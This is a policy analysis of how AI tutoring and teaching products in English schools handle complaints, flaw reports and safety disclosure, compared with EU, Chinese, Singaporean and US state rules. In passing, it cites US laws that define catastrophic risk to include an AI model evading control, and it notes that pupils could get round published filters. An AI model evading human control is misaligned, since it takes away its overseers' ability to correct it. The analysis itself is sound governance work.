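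The supplier shouldn't simply forward the pupil's conversation to the developer. The Department for Education rules out sharing personal data for further model training without a lawful basis. If a pupil under 18 owns the copyright in their written work, the department also requires the supplier to get permission from a parent or guardian before anyone uses it to train a model or improve a product. An invented conversation that triggers the same fault avoids both problems and may be more useful to the developer's engineers.

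A complaint is easier to raise when the supplier knows in advance whom to contact. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* is a form for requesting model documentation or complaining about the company's copyright commitments, and it directs security issues to a separate disclosure policy. If a supplier's AI tutor encouraged a pupil to keep a secret from their parents, that would not be a copyright complaint or, in the usual sense, a security issue, so the supplier would need another channel. Ideally, its contract would name one and state how quickly the developer must respond.

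In the EU, a supplier that builds a system on another company's general-purpose model can also complain to the European Commission if it believes the developer has broken its duties under Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act. These duties include giving certain information to companies that build on the model. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) calls for a signed complaint that gives reasons, and rules out anonymous ones. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the Commission keeps the complainant's data for ten years after closing the file, and the developer can get access to the file to defend itself. A small supplier will hesitate to file a complaint against a company it depends on. The channel is also of little use in an emergency, because it handles breaches of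 the Act, not repairs.

### The fix, the reply and the appeal

The supplier should write several variations of the conversation to test the fix, because a filter that blocks only the exact sentence in the complaint does little to correct the fault. It should add these variations to its regular tests and run the full set again, in case the fix has broken something else. It should also search its logs for other pupils who encountered the same fault and tell their schools. The person who signed the risk assessment decides whether the product returns to normal use, since the complaint may have shown that the original risk estimate was wrong.

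In its reply, the supplier should tell the complainant what happened, what it has changed and what it has decided not to change. "We have passed your feedback to the team" provides none of this information. If the supplier couldn't reproduce the fault, it should say so and explain how it tried. It can do this without revealing anything about other pupils.

A complainant who is unhappy with the reply needs someone outside the company to turn to. Ofcom's draft code provides for appeals, with targets for speed and accuracy at large or multi-risk services, but only for people whose own content or account a service has restricted. A parent can complain to a school about its choice of product, but the school can't order the supplier to change the product. A group of schools could fill this gap with contracts that name an independent reviewer and require the supplier to accept the reviewer's decision.

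### What a lack of complaints proves

A year without complaints can be weak evidence that a product is safe, because failures may go unreported. Suppose a product fails 5 times a year and each failure has a 10% chance of being reported. If the reports are independent, the chance of receiving no complaints that year is 0.9^5, or 59%.

| Chance that each failure leads to a complaint | Chance of no complaints after 5 failures | Chance of no complaints after 20 failures |
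|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% |
| 50% | 3% | About one in a million |

If 10% of failures are reported, the chance of receiving no complaints in a year falls below 5% only once there are at least 29 failures. A year without complaints is therefore reasonable evidence against there having been 30 failures, but very weak evidence against there having been five.

It is generous to assume that each failure is reported independently. If some schools don't know that the complaints form exists, they won't report any of their failures, and the supplier is more likely to receive no complaints at all, even if the average reporting rate is the same. The rate also depends on the type of fault. A teacher can see a wrong sum, but a safeguarding lead who receives no alert usually doesn't know there should have been one. The most serious failures may therefore be the least likely to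 be reported to the supplier.

The supplier can estimate the share of faults that users report by having staff review a sample of chats from its logs. If staff find 40 faults and users complained about 4 of them, the reporting rate is about 10%. Schools comparing products should be careful with raw complaint counts, because a supplier with a prominent complaint button and helpful staff will probably receive more complaints than one that hides its form.

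### What the law requires in the UK, the EU and China

Some jurisdictions have made parts of this route compulsory. Their rules differ in who complains to whom, and none covers every step.

| | Who reports to whom | Subject | Time limit | Current force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act, sections 21 and 32 | Users and affected people to the provider | Mainly illegal content, content harmful to children and breaches of safety duties | None in the Act | In force since 10 January 2024 |
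| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Any person or company to an authority | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | None in the article | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to an authority | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days | Original start date 2 August 2026, but high-risk duties in education start on 2 December 2027 |
| China's generative AI measures, Article 15 | The public to the provider | Generative AI services | The provider must publish its own | In force since 15 August 2023 |

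*Online Safety Act 2023, Section 21* (2023) covers services on which users share content, and *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 32* (2023) covers search services, including chatbots that search the live web. Both sections require a complaints procedure that is easy to access, easy to use (including by children) and transparent. The provider must take appropriate action on complaints and make its policies for handling them easily accessible. People can complain about illegal content, about the provider failing in its safety duties and, if children are likely to use the service, about content harmful to children. This right extends beyond users to "affected persons", who include parents and other adults responsible for a child on the service.

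Neither section sets a deadline, and Ofcom leaves most of the timing to companies. For complaints about breaches of safety duties, its draft code asks providers to keep to "timeframes the provider has determined are appropriate" and to nominate a person or team to direct each complaint to the right place. This is not much stricter than asking them to act "quickly". Still, if a provider tells a parent to expect a decision in five days and takes longer, the parent can fairly complain about the delay. Ofcom uses complaints as evidence about a service but does not settle individual cases.

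These duties do not currently cover standalone chatbots. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport is consulting on what to require of newly covered AI services, which could include a complaints procedure, though probably only for complaints about illegal content or conduct.

Article 85 of the EU AI Act allows any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks whether products on sale follow the rules. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the wording from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The complainant need not be a customer or have suffered harm. The authority must take complaints "into account" in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. The article does not entitle the complainant to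 a decision or a repair.

Which authority handles a complaint under the EU's AI Act depends on the system. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* accepts complaints only about systems that fall solely under its AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act. According to PPC Land, these are mostly systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A complaint about a small company's AI tutor that runs on another company's model goes to a national authority. Complainants using the Commission's tool must give their name and contact details, and they receive a reference number. The Commission may refer the complaint elsewhere if the complainant agrees.

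The complaint must also allege a breach of a duty that already applies. A parent can complain today that a chatbot did not disclose that it was a machine, because the Act's transparency duties took effect in August 2026. But until December 2027, they cannot rely on Article 9 to complain that the provider of an adaptive tutor neglected risk management.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to tell the authority when the system directly or indirectly leads to a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. It covers reports by companies, not complaints by the public. The law firm Jones Walker gives the deadlines as 2 to 15 days. The certification company AI CERTs lists 2 days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

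These time limits start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so the provider needs a working complaints route to meet them. If a parent's email about a pupil's injury sits unread in a support inbox for two weeks, the provider will find it hard to explain why it did not report the incident sooner.

*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a start date of 2 August 2026. But it will probably have little practical effect on AI in schools before December 2027, because only providers of high-risk systems have to report, and their main duties have been postponed, including in education. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in *AI Act* (2025), but both predate the postponement.

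China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 15 requires providers to set up a convenient way to complain, publish their procedure and time limit for replying, deal with complaints promptly and report back on the result. Users can also complain to the authorities under Article 18. The April 2023 public draft would have given providers three months to stop a model from producing the same unlawful content again, through retraining or similar methods. The final version dropped that limit, and Article 14 requires providers that discover illegal content to act promptly and report it to the authorities.

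Requiring suppliers to publish a time limit for handling safety complaints would be an easy improvement to the English standards. Each supplier would set its own limit, so the Department for Education would not have to choose one number of days for every product. A supplier could still set a long limit, but schools could compare limits before they buy.

### Complaints to the Information Commissioner

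Under governance, the Department for Education cites legal rights to complain, all of which come from data protection law. Article 77 of the UK GDPR lets people complain to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, about the handling of their personal data. Articles 78 and 79 cover legal action against the regulator and the organisation that handled the data, respectively. Section 165 of the Data Protection Act 2018 sets out what the regulator must do with a complaint. If the regulator does not respond properly or gives no update for three months, the complainant can ask a tribunal under section 166 to order it to make progress.

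Data protection law is also more specific about timing than the product safety standards. Since June 2026, organisations have had to acknowledge a data protection complaint within 30 days and respond to it without undue delay.

These rights apply to faults in the handling of data. The regulator could investigate a supplier that sold pupils' conversations to advertisers, or a product that recorded false information about a named pupil. If a chatbot sends a pupil's disclosure to the wrong member of staff, the pupil can complain that their personal data was improperly shared. If the chatbot doesn't pass the disclosure on to anyone, the pupil may be in greater danger but has a much weaker data protection complaint.

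People can also use data protection law to get evidence for other safety complaints. A pupil, or in many cases a parent acting for the pupil, can ask for a copy of the pupil's personal data, which will normally include the conversation. The organisation responsible, often the school, usually has one month to reply.

### Structured reports from researchers

Researchers who test AI products find faults before pupils do, but they often don't know whom to tell. Software security researchers have long used a process called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. A researcher reports a weakness privately, the company confirms and repairs it, and the researcher publishes the details after an agreed period. The agreed period gives the company time to protect its users and a reason not to delay the repair.

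This practice does not fully suit AI faults. A security hole usually has a specific cause that engineers can patch, whereas a chatbot may give harmful advice only once in a hundred conversations. People can also disagree about whether the advice was harmful. If the fault lies in a widely used model, dozens of products may share it.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard *AI flaw report* to address these problems. The researcher records which version of the system they tested, when and how the flaw appeared, which policy it breaks, how serious and common it seems, and whom it could affect. The paper also proposes legal protection for people who test in good faith and a shared system that sends each report to every company likely to have the same flaw. The shared system may be the most valuable part for schools. If a researcher found a fault in one homework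 chatbot, suppliers of the others could learn about it before a pupil encountered it.

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee focus on what happens after a report arrives. They want companies to document more fully what a model is for, so that a researcher can show where its behaviour departs from that purpose. An independent panel, rather than the company, would settle disputes about whether something counts as a flaw, which few complaints procedures allow.

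*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for reporting how well AI models perform, combines the two designs. Developers would link their published test results to a submission form, name the team that responds, and publish their review criteria and timelines for replies and decisions. If a submitted report proves correct, the developer would revise its results or retest the model.

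A parent should not have to estimate how common a flaw is or know which version of a model was running. Support staff can fill in those details from the logs, so that engineers receive a parent's vague complaint in the same form as a researcher's report. Suppliers can also invite researchers to test their products, but should give them separate accounts with no access to real pupils' conversations.

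### Protected channels for employees

An employee who knows that managers ignored an accurate complaint may be able to report the problem outside the company. In the UK, whistleblowing law protects workers who report a danger to health or safety to their employer or, under stricter conditions, to certain regulators. In the EU, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to certain AI companies report breaches of the Act anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can all use it, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, people who report breaches of the Act have also had legal protection against retaliation, as Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) had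 announced. The tool covers only companies that the AI Office supervises, so an engineer at a small education company that uses another developer's model would normally have to report to a national authority instead.

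## What suppliers are asked to publish about their safety decisions

Complaints and whistleblowers reveal faults one at a time, usually after something has gone wrong. The Department for Education also wants suppliers to make their policies and processes for AI safety decisions available in advance. A supplier could meet this request with a two-page policy, and a school that read it might still not know whether anyone had tested the product. "Disclosure" can mean at least four things, shown here using the invented maths tutor as an example.

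| What the supplier discloses | Example | What a school still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: who decides, and by what rule | The head of safety approves each release, and must refuse if the tutor might mishandle more than 0.1% of disclosures of self-harm | Whether the company followed its rule |
| Evidence: test results | 3,000 test conversations, no failures | Whether anyone with authority thought that was enough |
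| Decision: what the supplier released, restricted or withdrew, and why | Released for ages 11 to 16, but not for primary schools, because nobody had tested it with younger children | Whether the decision held up in use |
| Record: complaints and changes since release | 12 safety complaints, 9 of them justified, and a new filter in October | How many faults nobody reported |

Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) made similar distinctions in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, which sorted 831 measures for reducing AI risk from 13 published frameworks. They separate governance disclosure, which covers a company's structures, decision rules and commitments, from risk disclosure, incident reporting and documentation of the system itself. No category is devoted to the decision about a particular product. Governance disclosure comes closest, but it mainly covers how a company decides, while a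 school usually wants to know what the company decided about the tutor the school is considering.

### What the English standards ask for

Under the governance part of the product safety standards, suppliers are asked mainly for their policies. A supplier can meet it without disclosing test results, its reasons for releasing a product or how many complaints it received. "Made available" is also weaker than "published", since a supplier could send its policy only to schools that ask for it.

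For products that pupils use, the Department for Education asks for more in other parts of the standards. Under cognitive development, it expects suppliers to publish records of expert oversight and a child-development impact plan. The plan should include design hypotheses, for example that hints will get pupils to attempt more problems alone. Under mental health, the department wants developers to publish a crisis protocol, a policy specific enough that a safeguarding lead could check it against what happened to a pupil.

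Records of expert oversight could come close to disclosing decisions. If a psychologist advised against letting the tutor remember personal details and the supplier went ahead anyway, a full record would show the advice and the outcome. But the department does not say what a record must contain, so a list of names and meeting dates might be enough.

The department expects suppliers to publish what they will measure in their impact plan, but does not clearly ask them to publish the results. A supplier could announce that it will track how often pupils start a problem unaided, find after a year that they do so less often than before, and not publish that finding.

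The department expects none of these documents for a lesson planner that only teachers use, but it wants every supplier to support claims about a product's impact or capabilities with "robust and transparent evidence". This discourages exaggerated claims, though a supplier that makes no claims has less to prove.

Oak National Academy's *AI in education*, which describes the organisation's own AI assistant, Aila, suggests that schools ask who is responsible if something goes wrong, how safety decisions are made and who reviews them. Schools should also ask, it suggests, whether anyone is still monitoring and improving the tool or whether compliance was a one-off exercise. A supplier needs a record of changes to show that this work is continuing, because a policy document that names the people responsible does not show that they are still doing it.

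### Two statements about the same tutor

A supplier of the maths tutor might put this on its website:

> Pupil safety is central to our work. Our tutor has multiple layers of safeguards, which our experts review regularly in line with best practice.

Or it might write this:

> Our head of safety approved version 3.2 of our tutor for pupils aged 11 to 16 on 14 May 2026. We release a version only if tests show, with 95% confidence, that it mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000 disclosures of self-harm. Version 3.2 correctly handled all 3,000 test conversations, which two former safeguarding leads wrote in English. We have not approved the tutor for primary schools because we have not tested it with younger children. We will repeat the tests by 14 November 2026, or sooner if we change the model.

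A school would find it hard to show that anything in the first statement was false, but it could challenge the second in several ways. It could ask to see a sample of the tests. If many of its pupils sometimes write in Polish, it could point out that the results do not cover writing in Polish. If no new results had appeared by 15 November, it could ask why. Yet the second statement takes under a minute to read and does not reveal how the filter works.

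### Singapore's info card

Singapore has the most detailed guidance on what to tell the users of a finished chatbot. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots on 20 July 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore new transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots* (2026). The guidelines centre on a "chatbot info card", which gives users the essential facts about a chatbot in one place. The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display ‘info cards’* (2026) reports that Josephine Teo, the minister who launched the guidelines, compared the card to a medicine label.

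The authority, known as IMDA, addresses the guidelines to "deployers", the organisations that make a chatbot available. In most cases the deployer is the supplier. IMDA chose deployers because users expect answers from them first when something goes wrong. Model providers should give deployers up-to-date information. The guidelines cover chatbots for customers or the public, including general-purpose assistants, companion chatbots and customer service bots, but not tools meant only for an organisation's own staff.

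IMDA interviewed local users and built the card around four things they wanted to know:

- **What the chatbot is for.** The card covers its capabilities, its limitations and any prohibited uses, including age restrictions.
- **How reliable and safe it is.** Deployers describe the common risks, the safeguards, the residual risks and the precautions that users should take.
- **What happens to users' data.** This includes what the deployer collects, who can see it, whether it trains models and how users can delete it or opt out.
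- **How to report a problem.** Users should learn which channel to use, what they can report and how the deployer will acknowledge and follow up the report.

The guidelines are voluntary, but IMDA strongly encourages a minimum. The card should contain at least one "substantive disclosure" in each area, meaning a concrete statement that users can act on. IMDA says "we take safety seriously" would not be enough on its own. The deployer should show a short safety statement and a link to the card before a user's first conversation, and keep the card easy to access afterwards.

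The standard is still easy to meet. In IMDA's example, a supplier would meet it by warning that the chatbot can make factual errors and that users should verify its answers before relying on them for important decisions. The advice is useful, but it applies to every chatbot on the market, so it doesn't help a parent choose between two of them.

An annex suggests much fuller disclosure. For each risk, the deployer can state which harms it has addressed, what safeguards it uses, how it knows they work and what limitations remain. For users under 18, the suggested safeguards include age checks, restricted features, stricter moderation and session limits. The deployer can also explain what controls parents have. For companion chatbots, it can describe how the product responds to someone who expresses distress or thoughts of self-harm. These suggestions would suit the maths tutor well, although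 it was not designed as a companion.

"How the deployer knows the safeguards are working" is probably the most valuable line in the annex, because it calls for evidence. But IMDA softens it by letting suppliers give a description of their testing or an "assurance statement" instead of numerical scores. The supplier of the maths tutor could write that it tests its self-harm detector thoroughly before each release, without disclosing how many tests it ran.

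IMDA also advises writing the text for readers with a secondary school education, which deployers can check with a readability formula such as Flesch-Kincaid. Summaries should come first, with details behind links or drop-down menus. A company with several closely related chatbots can publish one card for all of them if it highlights the differences and explains how users can tell which one they are using.

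The card should be ready by the time outsiders can use the chatbot, even in a pilot. IMDA wants parents to be able to research a chatbot before they let a child use it. The deployer should update the card within a reasonable time if it switches to a significantly different model, changes its filters noticeably, adds a feature such as web browsing or finds that many people use the chatbot for a risky purpose it was not built for. Minor model upgrades and changes to the interface may not need an update. Each card can include the date of its last revision and the version of the chatbot it describes, which would help with a complaint by showing what the supplier was telling users at the time.

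Deployers need not reveal proprietary designs, or system details and vulnerabilities that would help an attacker. They need to disclose only what is reasonably available to them, and IMDA does not expect them to vouch for a model provider's internal safety tests. This is realistic, but it leaves the card incomplete on the parts of the product that the supplier knows least about.

The card is strongest on evidence, if a deployer follows the annex. It explains how to complain but does not include a record of past complaints, name the person who approved the release, or state the rule they applied. The English standards call for that rule but do not provide a format that an ordinary parent could read. A supplier could combine the two by adding a few lines about its safety decisions to an info card.

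There may be few cards so far. The Straits Times' *New transparency guidelines for genAI chatbots* reported in July that Google, Meta, DBS Bank, Singapore Airlines and others would introduce theirs over the following 12 months. The National Library Board and the Health Promotion Board plan to refer to the guidelines for their own public chatbots, according to GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity?*. A parliamentary question has since raised compulsory disclosure for sensitive uses, including those involving children. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information replied that the guidelines are a voluntary baseline and that it would consider the nature of the harms and how well existing measures work. IMDA also intends to work with sector regulators and mentions education as one area where AI is spreading.

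### What the largest model developers must publish

American states have gone further than Singapore by making publication compulsory, but only for model developers. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer counts as large if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

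A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework describes, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model, uses outside assessors and responds to serious incidents. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

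Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day they release it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that this duty applies to all frontier developers, whatever their revenue. The basic report gives the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps they took under the framework.

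The framework is a policy, and the transparency report need only summarise what the company assessed and found. The company must give a reason if it relaxes its rules, but it does not have to explain in either document why it judged a particular model safe enough to release.

California relies on disclosure partly because Governor Newsom vetoed a broader, tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill that followed as "very light-touch" and said it relies on transparency to ensure safety and accountability.

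New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of California's publication duties almost word for word. It differs slightly in requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. More importantly, a new office in the state's financial regulator may add publication requirements, including for information to be published after a critical safety incident.

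Illinois followed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the same framework and transparency reports, with the summaries in a machine-readable format so that outsiders can check claims more easily. A large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

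The auditor in Illinois checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The published report must describe any material departures and the reasons for them, so it could reveal some individual decisions. But a developer with a lax framework could still pass. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that the framework and audit duties start a year later. The firm considers the three state laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice.

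| | What the public can read | What the developer may withhold | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, reasons for changing it, transparency reports | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security or break another law | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same documents | The same | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same documents, plus an audit summary and a redacted audit report | The same | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
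| EU code of practice | Contact details, and for the most advanced models a summary of the framework and model report where needed | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards | Published in July 2025 and voluntary |

All three states require a developer that redacts a document to describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and to keep the full version for five years. Developers also send a state agency reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but the laws exempt both from public records requests. The agencies will publish yearly reports on incidents, starting in California in 2027, but they will anonymise and combine the information, so a school could learn that serious incidents had occurred but not whose model was involved.

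Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's transparency and copyright chapters are open to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter concerns only the few that make the most advanced models.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* is mostly about documents for regulators and suppliers. One of its purposes is to help companies that build on a model integrate it and meet their own legal duties. Developers keep the documentation for at least ten years and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must publish contact details and normally provide the documents to a company building on the model within 14 days. The code only recommends publishing the documents themselves,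 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), developers publish summaries of their safety framework and model reports if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. This condition gives developers considerable discretion over whether to publish.

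The 14-day rule may be more useful to the supplier of a maths tutor than all the public documents, but a supplier that sells only in England may not be able to rely on it.

### Why these documents rarely answer a school's question

A parent will learn almost nothing from the model developer's framework about whether the maths tutor will notice a child in distress. The three state laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The tutor in the example might mishandle five disclosures a year, but each would be a separate incident involving one child, so none would fit the definition. A developer could therefore comply fully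 without publishing anything about how its model responds to a distressed twelve-year-old.

The developer also reports on the model, not on the product that the school buys, and a supplier that uses a smaller model may find that no report exists. IMDA chose to focus on applications because most people use generative AI through a product and never deal with the underlying model.

A transparency report can still help a school, because it must list the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. If the report shows that the developer does not intend the model for children, the school can ask the supplier why it used the model to build a tutor.

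### Comparing products and holding suppliers to their word

Published information lets a school compare products before buying one, but only if suppliers report the same things in the same way. If one supplier reports that its filter catches 99% of harmful messages and another reports 4 incidents per 100,000 chats, the school can't tell from those figures which tutor is safer.

EvalCards, a proposal by Dhar and colleagues, asks model developers to fill in a short standard form about their tests. The researchers reviewed 68 papers and found that reports of test results often leave out details that readers need to repeat a test, are hard to find or understand, and give outsiders no clear way to challenge them. The form lists the languages and types of input tested and, for each ability, the test, the score, the scoring method and the style of prompt. Prompts matter because the same model can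 score quite differently when the wording or the number of worked examples changes. The form has separate parts for safety tests and outside risk assessments.

The researchers filled in sample cards from existing public reports and found gaps. The card for a small version of OLMo 2, an open model, lists a score of 80.6 on a set of safety tests, but the scoring method is marked "N.A", so a reader can't tell what the score measures. The card for a small Qwen3 model lists 63 languages but no safety results. An empty box on a card makes a missing safety test obvious, while a reader of an ordinary report might not notice it.

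Dhar and colleagues also explain why older formats fall short. Model cards, introduced in 2019, predate today's general-purpose models and have no dedicated space for safety evaluations. FactSheets, also from 2019, are suppliers' declarations about a whole AI service. The researchers find them awkward because a service can combine several models and its results depend on how a customer uses it. But a school buys the whole service, so it needs information at that level. A form for classroom products could cover the service, as FactSheets do, and borrow the precise fields for test results from EvalCards.

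Publication also gives outsiders a standard to hold the supplier to. IMDA argues that universal safety thresholds may be impractical because risks vary so much between products, and that deployers should therefore at least state their own commitments so the public can judge them. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An English school could get a similar effect by copying the supplier's published threshold and review date into their contract.

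### Objections to publishing

Some suppliers worry that publication helps attackers. If the maths tutor's supplier listed every phrase that its filter catches, pupils would soon share ways round it. This is a good reason to withhold the list, but not the failure rate, the number of tests or the name of the person who approved the release. It is harder to decide whether to publish a known weakness, such as poor detection of self-harm in Polish. Publishing it might lead a few pupils to exploit it, but schools that don't know about it will rely on alerts that may not arrive. The supplier should tell affected schools privately at once, and publish the weakness when it has a fix or has restricted the product.

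Trade secrets are usually a weaker objection, because a competitor would gain little from learning that the head of safety signs off releases or that the threshold is 0.1%. The test conversations are more valuable because they took time and expertise to write, and publishing them would let others train a product to pass. The supplier can keep them private and publish how many there are, who wrote them and what they cover. IMDA similarly says that deployers should convey what protections exist and how effective they have been, without revealing how the protections work.

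A company that decides for itself what is secret may also hide embarrassing results. The American rule that developers must describe and justify their redactions makes this a little harder, and in Illinois the auditor can see the unredacted versions. The English standards don't specify what a supplier may withhold from its published policies. A simple addition would be to ask suppliers to state what they have left out and why.

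A more serious objection is that lawyers will write the text and keep it vague. Penalties can make this worse, because a company that faces a fine for breaking its own framework has a good reason to promise as little as possible. A statement such as "We consider a range of factors before release" is almost impossible to breach. Longer documents don't help, because they can be just as vague.

Fixed fields for the threshold, the number of failures and the date work better than free text because they leave little room for cautious legal wording. A company can still choose a weak threshold, but buyers can then see that it is weak. Researchers who score companies on disclosure similarly look for specific items instead of judging the general tone.

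Disclosure forms work properly only if most suppliers fill them in. If one supplier reports that its AI tutor failed 3 of 1,000 tests and a rival publishes nothing, the supplier that reported may lose the sale, even if the rival's tutor would have failed 30. A school can correct for this by treating an empty box as a bad result, and a large group of schools can refuse to consider any product without a completed form.

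## What suppliers' published documents show

Published documents are the easiest evidence to obtain about the three mechanisms, because reading them doesn't require a supplier's permission. Several suppliers have published web pages that respond to the Department for Education's standards one by one. Such a page is a *self-declaration*, a supplier's statement that it meets a standard, which nobody else has checked.

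### Three suppliers on governance

Teachmate provides AI tools for teachers and has more than 380,000 educators among its users. Aila is the lesson-planning assistant of Oak National Academy, a government-funded body at arm's length from the department. Skye, a spoken maths tutor made by Third Space Learning, is the only one of the three that talks to pupils.

Teachmate has published two statements, one on the 2025 expectations and one on the 2026 standards. For Aila, *Looking for an AI tool you can trust for use in education?* (Clark, 2025) covers the 2025 expectations, and *Choosing AI for your school?* (Urquhart, 2026) covers the 2026 standards. Third Space Learning's guide for schools, *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards*, gives the answers for Skye and explains how to question other suppliers.

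| Governance answer | Risk assessment | Where complaints go | Time limit for complaints | How safety decisions are made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachmate, 2025 | Asserted, not reproduced | Privacy policy | None in the statement | Not covered |
| Teachmate, 2026 | Asserted, not reproduced | Privacy policy | None in the statement | Not covered |
| Aila, 2025 | Not mentioned | Feedback form on the platform | None in the statement | Not covered |
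| Aila, 2026 | Not mentioned | Email address | None in the statement | Within Oak's "wider institutional framework" |
| Skye, 2026 | Not mentioned | A "formal complaints process" | None in the statement | Named roles, with policies on a separate page |

Under governance, only Teachmate says it assesses risks. It says it does so periodically, when a model changes or when it launches a feature or adds a tool, which is slightly more than the department asks for. But Teachmate gives no date, result or name, so a school can't tell when the last assessment took place. The wording barely changed between the two statements.

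Third Space Learning lists risk assessments among the things the department wants but leaves them out of its answer for Skye. It also omits them from its description of a strong answer on governance, which lists a named person, published policies, a complaints process and evidence of outside scrutiny. A school that relied on that checklist could approve a product without asking for a risk assessment.

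Some people would have trouble finding the complaints routes. A teacher whose lesson plan contained a dangerous experiment would probably not think to look in Teachmate's privacy policy, which is mainly about personal data. The teacher would also need to act quickly, because Teachmate keeps its log of outputs for only 28 days. Oak improved its route slightly by replacing a form on the platform with an email address, which a parent without an account could use, although Urquhart mentions only teachers.

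Third Space Learning says its staff will review the warning and contact the school's safeguarding lead within 24 hours if Skye picks up signs of distress. Its published documents give no deadline for replying to complaints, such as one from a head teacher that Skye had missed a distressed pupil.

Third Space Learning gives the fullest answer on safety decisions. Its chief operating officer is the designated safeguarding officer and has a deputy, its chief executive leads on safeguarding at board level, and the board receives quarterly updates. These people are responsible for safeguarding pupils, but the guide does not say whether they also decide when a new version of Skye is ready for release.

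Oak advises schools to ask how suppliers make safety decisions, but Urquhart says of Aila only that accountability "sits with us". The same article does disclose one safety decision and the reason for it. Aila will not write lessons on self-harm because the subject needs nuance and specialist expertise. A few more disclosures like this would help schools more than a general statement about governance.

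Third Space Learning's summary table also describes Skye's governance as "DfE-audited". Further down, the company explains that the department audited its safeguarding processes every term for four years as part of the National Tutoring Programme. The department first published expectations for AI products in January 2025, so four years of audits cannot have checked compliance with them. A reader who saw only the table might well think the department had audited Skye against those expectations.

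These suppliers should be among the best informed, because Teachmate's chief executive and chief technology officer worked with the department on the standards and Oak contributed to the 2025 version. If even they say little about risk assessments and safety decisions, the department's wording is probably part of the reason. A supplier that doesn't know what counts as a "clear" risk assessment will find it safer to say that it has one than to publish it.

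None of this shows that the products are unsafe, since any of the three suppliers may have a thorough assessment that it would send to a school on request. But the declarations are not evidence of safety either, because the supplier sets the questions, answers them and judges the answers. 2Simple's *Purple Mash AI Alignment with DfE Generative AI* shows this unusually clearly, because it rates the company's own product "Aligned" for filtering.

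### Two indexes of model developers

Outside researchers can reduce this problem by asking every company the same questions and scoring the answers themselves. The two indexes described here cover model developers, not suppliers of classroom products, but they are still useful for judging the method, and many school products run on these developers' models.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator met. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products can run on. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators and covers their conduct as well as their openness. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

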